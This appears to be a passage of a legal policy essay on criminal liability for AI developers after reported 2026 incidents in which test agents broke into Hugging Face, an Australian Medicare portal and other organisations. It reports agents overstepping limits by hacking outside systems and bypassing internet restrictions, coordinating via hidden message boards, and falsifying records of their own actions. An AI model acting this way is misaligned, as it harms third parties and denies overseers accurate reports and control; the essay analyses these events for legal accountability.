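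Two grades of criminal fault are still better than one. In Mott and Solomon's experiments, people applied "knowingly" more strictly when they also heard the definition of recklessness. A judge in an AI case should therefore explain both knowledge and recklessness, even if the prosecutor has charged only the more serious offence.

These results raise a problem for *Ruan*, in which the Supreme Court trusted juries to decide what a doctor actually knew. The 2018 experiments suggest that many jurors would convict on a strong suspicion. They also cast some doubt on prosecutors' old complaint that knowledge is too hard to prove. But juries acquitted Forkner and Scrushy despite damaging evidence, and defence lawyers in a real trial spend weeks pointing out gaps in the evidence. Judges could help by asking jurors to identify the message or conversation from which the defendant learned the truth.

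A certificate would work best if each fact had one named signer, because people behave worse when they share a decision. Failed results should reach the signer without her having to ask.

The Danish law is a better model for incident reports than general immunity. It protected only prompt reports, excluded the worst conduct and punished failure to report. An AI law could protect an engineer who reports her own mistake within three days, but not an executive who orders a dangerous release and then reports it. The 30 days that vehicle makers' staff have to correct a misleading report would be too long for a model already in public use. The regulator would also need enough inspectors for people to expect a hidden incident to be discovered.

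The evidence is much less useful to legislators for setting the length of prison terms. No study cited here compares a five-year maximum with a 20-year one for a corporate safety offence. A legislature may still choose the longer term because it thinks the conduct deserves it. If it wants to prevent accidents, it has better evidence for paying inspectors and publishing what they find.

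## What AI companies knew in the 2026 incidents, and which offences could apply

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies described the break-ins as unintended. Whether anyone could be guilty of a crime therefore depends largely on what people at each company knew beforehand and what they did about it. The public record gives dates for some of this, but most of those dates come from the companies themselves.

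### Three warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

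The table follows the chronology that OpenAI published in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | How it learned | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw it | The chronology records no response |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity came from an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | A monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
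| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a software service the agents used | A second alert, then an investigation | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and added restrictions |
| 7 July | Nothing new recorded | – | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Somebody had hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's public announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
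| 19 July | Agents were behaving unexpectedly inside OpenAI's own systems | A third alert | Investigated, then stopped the running ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Its own agents had probably hacked Hugging Face | It compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 25 July | – | – | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

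People at OpenAI received three warnings before the intrusion, but the same people did not receive all three. On 27 June, responders knew that the agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or see why the agents' communication mattered. If both statements are right, a prosecutor might try to combine the employees' knowledge against the company, as in *Bank of New England*, but not against one of the leaders.

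Within two days of the July alert, the strongest warning, OpenAI had restricted the service and told the manufacturer about the flaw. Whether it was careless to resume testing on 7 July depends on what the person who approved it knew about the events of May and June. The chronology does not identify that person. It also does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue, or record whom the team in May told about what it had seen.

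OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve the test and nobody intended the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This concession is fair evidence of what the company understood in August, but weak evidence of what anyone understood in June.

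### What the outside investigators could see

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

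The investigators studied the agents, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so their findings contain little about which managers knew what. They did not check OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR has since argued that outside investigators need to be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

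METR found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator would therefore need to check an agent's log against other records before relying on it as evidence.

METR also found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Treating this as OpenAI's knowledge would be a mistake, because no known court decision has attributed an AI model's knowledge to the company that runs it.

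It is doubtful whether California's incident-reporting rule covered the intrusion. Nobody was injured, so the loss-of-control category does not apply. The falsified transcripts might bring the intrusion within the category for models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to produce it. Even if the rule applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report to the state, and it told the public within about a day of linking its agents to the attack.

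By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the affected family of models had stopped, but on 29 July the company shut down another version from the same family that it had since found. An officer who had certified on 23 July that the shutdown was complete would have been wrong without lying. A law on halt orders should let a company correct such a mistake quickly, provided that it had searched properly.

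### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal denied it access to some information. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

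OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and notified the government on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, which may be the same date in a different time zone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

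No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in during the first 54 days of the 84-day delay. The company may have monitored its agents badly, but a person cannot knowingly conceal something they have not noticed. Its security team did know for the remaining 30 days, and the reason for that wait is unclear. Staff might have been checking the finding, working through many others, or treating it as a low priority.

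Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government. The criticism is reasonable, but a concealment charge would need a legal duty to disclose, and none of the American AI laws described earlier requires a developer to notify a foreign government. Australian law might impose a duty of its own, and a government taskforce is examining the legal position. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the taskforce would consider what it means to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). He also called the practical impact relatively minor.

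Australia's handling of the email shows why a reporting law should specify who must receive a report. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent. If a law had required OpenAI to notify "the government" by 10 September, lawyers could have argued about whether an unread email was enough.

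### Anthropic's disclosure

According to MeriTalk, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside companies and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured and dates the earliest to April.

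A prosecutor would most need to know when somebody at Anthropic first learned of the access, but MeriTalk's summary doesn't give that date. If Anthropic discovered all three cases during a review in July, it had no chance to act on the first before the others occurred. Later tests would be much harder to defend if a tester had warned the company in April.

Outside test environments add another difficulty, because a contractor might notice a problem months before the developer does, and the contractor's knowledge would not necessarily count as the developer's. Developers could contractually require testers to report any unexpected internet access within a day, which would improve safety and make it harder for the developers' managers to claim ignorance.

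### What the companies paused afterwards

Both companies later stopped some of their work. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

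In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

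If California's account is right, the software raised the alarm two hours before the reviewers acted. They may not have seen it, so the delay alone does not make them guilty of ignoring it. The law could reduce such delays by requiring the software to stop the run automatically and letting a person restart it.

A pause is not an admission of guilt. American courts generally do not allow evidence of later safety improvements to prove that a company was at fault before it made them, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. But the investigations behind a pause affect what managers know from then on. After August 2026, an OpenAI manager would find it hard to claim they had never heard that agents might escape a test.

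### Investigations and a civil lawsuit

By the start of December 2026, no prosecutor was publicly known to have charged anyone over these incidents or opened a criminal investigation into the companies or their staff. Prosecutors often investigate in secret, so an investigation may still exist. Reuters reported that the FBI had been alerted to the Hugging Face hack, but this does not mean that the FBI is investigating OpenAI's employees.

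The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, has an industry-wide inquiry that is not criminal. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The Commission can sue companies in civil court, but it has to refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

The other inquiry is in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). A prosecutor making that claim would have to prove that a particular person was reckless in the legal sense. Congress cannot prosecute, but section 1001 applies to knowingly false statements in an investigation that a congressional committee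 has authorised.

Several states are also investigating. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could test responsibly (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). Their letter gave OpenAI notice of the states' concerns, but it was not a legally binding halt order.

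Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws. According to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Delaware's Department of Justice served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The department handles both civil and criminal cases, so the subpoena alone does not show which it might bring.

California went furthest when Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a civil lawsuit on 16 November accusing OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety and "knowingly" developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed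 to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. This difference does not prove that OpenAI lied, because the company may not have had to publish every incident, and many may have been minor. If an officer had certified the 27 as a complete list, a prosecutor would have a specific statement to check.

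Bonta wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting violations differently could produce a much larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, the ordered changes and the loss of profits could matter much more than the penalties.

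### One test, six versions

Suppose an American developer is testing how well a new model can hack. On the tenth day an agent escapes from the test and deletes the appointment records of a group of hospitals. Staff restore the records within two days, and nobody is hurt. The head of research had the authority to stop the test.

This section assumes that Congress has created two new crimes. The first is knowingly making a false statement of fact in a safety certificate, which the head of research must send to a federal regulator every week. The certificate must list each critical finding and state whether it is still open. The second crime is knowingly continuing an activity after an official has ordered the company to halt it and a judge has confirmed the order.

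The six versions differ as follows:

1. **Unforeseeable.** The agent used a fault that no careful company would have found, and nothing unusual had happened earlier.
2. **Unread report.** On the third day a tester emailed her that agents had reached the internet in four of 60 runs. She did not open the email, and certified that there were no open findings.
3. **Honest disagreement.** She read the report, asked two engineers about it and concluded that the four cases were logging errors. She listed the finding as closed and gave her reasons.
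4. **Accepted risk.** She thought the finding was probably right and could put hospitals at risk, but did not want to lose a week. She listed it as open and continued the test.
5. **False certificate.** She believed the finding was right, left it unresolved and certified that no findings were open.
6. **Defied order.** The company received a confirmed halt order on the fifth day. She read it, kept the test running and later deleted the logs so that federal investigators would not find them.

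The table gives the likely result for her if prosecutors can prove these facts. It covers only the main offences, and state laws vary.

| Version | State of mind | Existing US offence | Certificate offence | Defied-order offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | No fault | None | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unread report | Negligent, if her failure to read it was a gross lapse | Probably none, because nobody died | Not guilty, unless she also certified that she had read all reports | Not guilty |
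| Honest disagreement | No criminal fault if her conclusion was reasonable; possibly negligent if it was not | Probably none | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Accepted risk | Reckless | Possibly endangerment under state law | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| False certificate | Knowing as to the lie, and reckless as to the danger | Section 1001, up to 5 years, if she also knew that lying was unlawful | Guilty | Not guilty |
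| Defied order | Knowing, with intent to obstruct | Section 1519, up to 20 years for deleting the logs; contempt if a court itself ordered the halt | Guilty only if she also signed a false certificate | Guilty |

Federal hacking law does not help much in any of these cases. Section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code broadly requires a person to intentionally access a computer without authority or intentionally damage one. Its offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional unauthorised access. In the fourth version, she accepted the risk of a break-in without intending one. Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents seems meant to fill this gap.

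Many states have an offence of recklessly endangering another person, based on the Model Penal Code, but California has no general version. The Code's offence requires a danger of death or serious injury. Deleting appointments might create that danger if it delayed urgent surgery, but probably not if it delayed routine eye tests.

If a patient died, she might be guilty of manslaughter in the fourth version and of negligent homicide in the second. The prosecutor would have to prove that the break-in caused the death. For manslaughter, the prosecutor would also have to prove that she was aware of a risk that someone would die, not just of a risk that an agent would reach the internet.

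The public record is not enough to place any real employee in one of these rows. On 27 June, for example, on-call staff advised OpenAI that its test could continue. They resemble the officer in the third version if they weighed the evidence honestly and thought the activity was contained, and the officer in the fourth only if they recognised a serious danger and accepted it. The chronology does not give their reasons, and they may also have lacked the authority to stop the test.

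### Whether existing criminal law is enough

An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that the simplest way to control AI companies is to use existing criminal and civil laws. The author thinks executives would be more careful if they expected to lose their money and perhaps go to prison after a disaster. The author does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or prosecute fairly, and so relies mainly on state prosecutors and private lawsuits.

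There is a good case for this. Existing offences with long maximum sentences already cover the lie in the fifth version and the deleted logs in the sixth, and manslaughter covers some of the worst outcomes. Courts have interpreted these laws for decades, and because they apply to every industry, a prosecutor doesn't need a definition of "frontier developer" or "superintelligence".

A court can also issue something like a halt order under existing law. If Bonta persuades a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing, anyone who knowingly disobeys the order could be punished for contempt. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly in an emergency. But the government must first show that the company is probably breaking some law, which is difficult when no law specifies how a developer must contain a model during a test.

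The largest gap is in the fourth version, where an officer who recognises a serious danger and continues may be guilty of no offence if nobody dies. The 2026 incidents would fall into the same gap even if investigators found clear evidence of recklessness, because nobody is known to have been physically hurt. The two new offences in the example do not close the gap, because the officer told the truth on the certificate and received no order. A legislature would have to either create the kind of offence discussed earlier, based on a specific warning, or leave such cases to civil penalties.

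The article compares careless AI testing to drunk driving, which is a crime even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone. But the comparison supports a new law, because legislatures had to make drunk driving a separate offence. Most drivers can be convicted on a measured alcohol level without proof that they drove badly. No American law sets a similar limit for testing an AI model.

Relying on the states also gives up some of the strongest existing penalties. The long sentences for false statements and destroyed records come from federal offences, which normally do not apply if a company officer deceives only state officials. In California, destroying evidence to keep it out of an investigation is usually a misdemeanour.

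The sixth version also shows how existing penalties can miss the main danger. The head of research could face 20 years in prison under section 1519 for deleting the logs. If she openly defied an administrative halt order but kept every log, section 1519 would not apply, and she could face no criminal charge for running the dangerous test. Prosecutors would have a strong reason to search for deleted files, even though stopping the test mattered more. The FRONTIER Act's ten-year offence would correct this.

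There is a serious argument for leaving the fourth version to civil law. OpenAI ran these tests partly to decide which safeguards its models needed. If a manager could go to prison because a risky test went wrong, her company might test less and release models without knowing what they could do. A new offence would therefore have to allow dangerous tests run under proper controls.

Any such offence could apply only to future conduct, because the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from criminalizing acts retroactively. Prosecutors would have to charge conduct from 2026 under the laws in force at the time.
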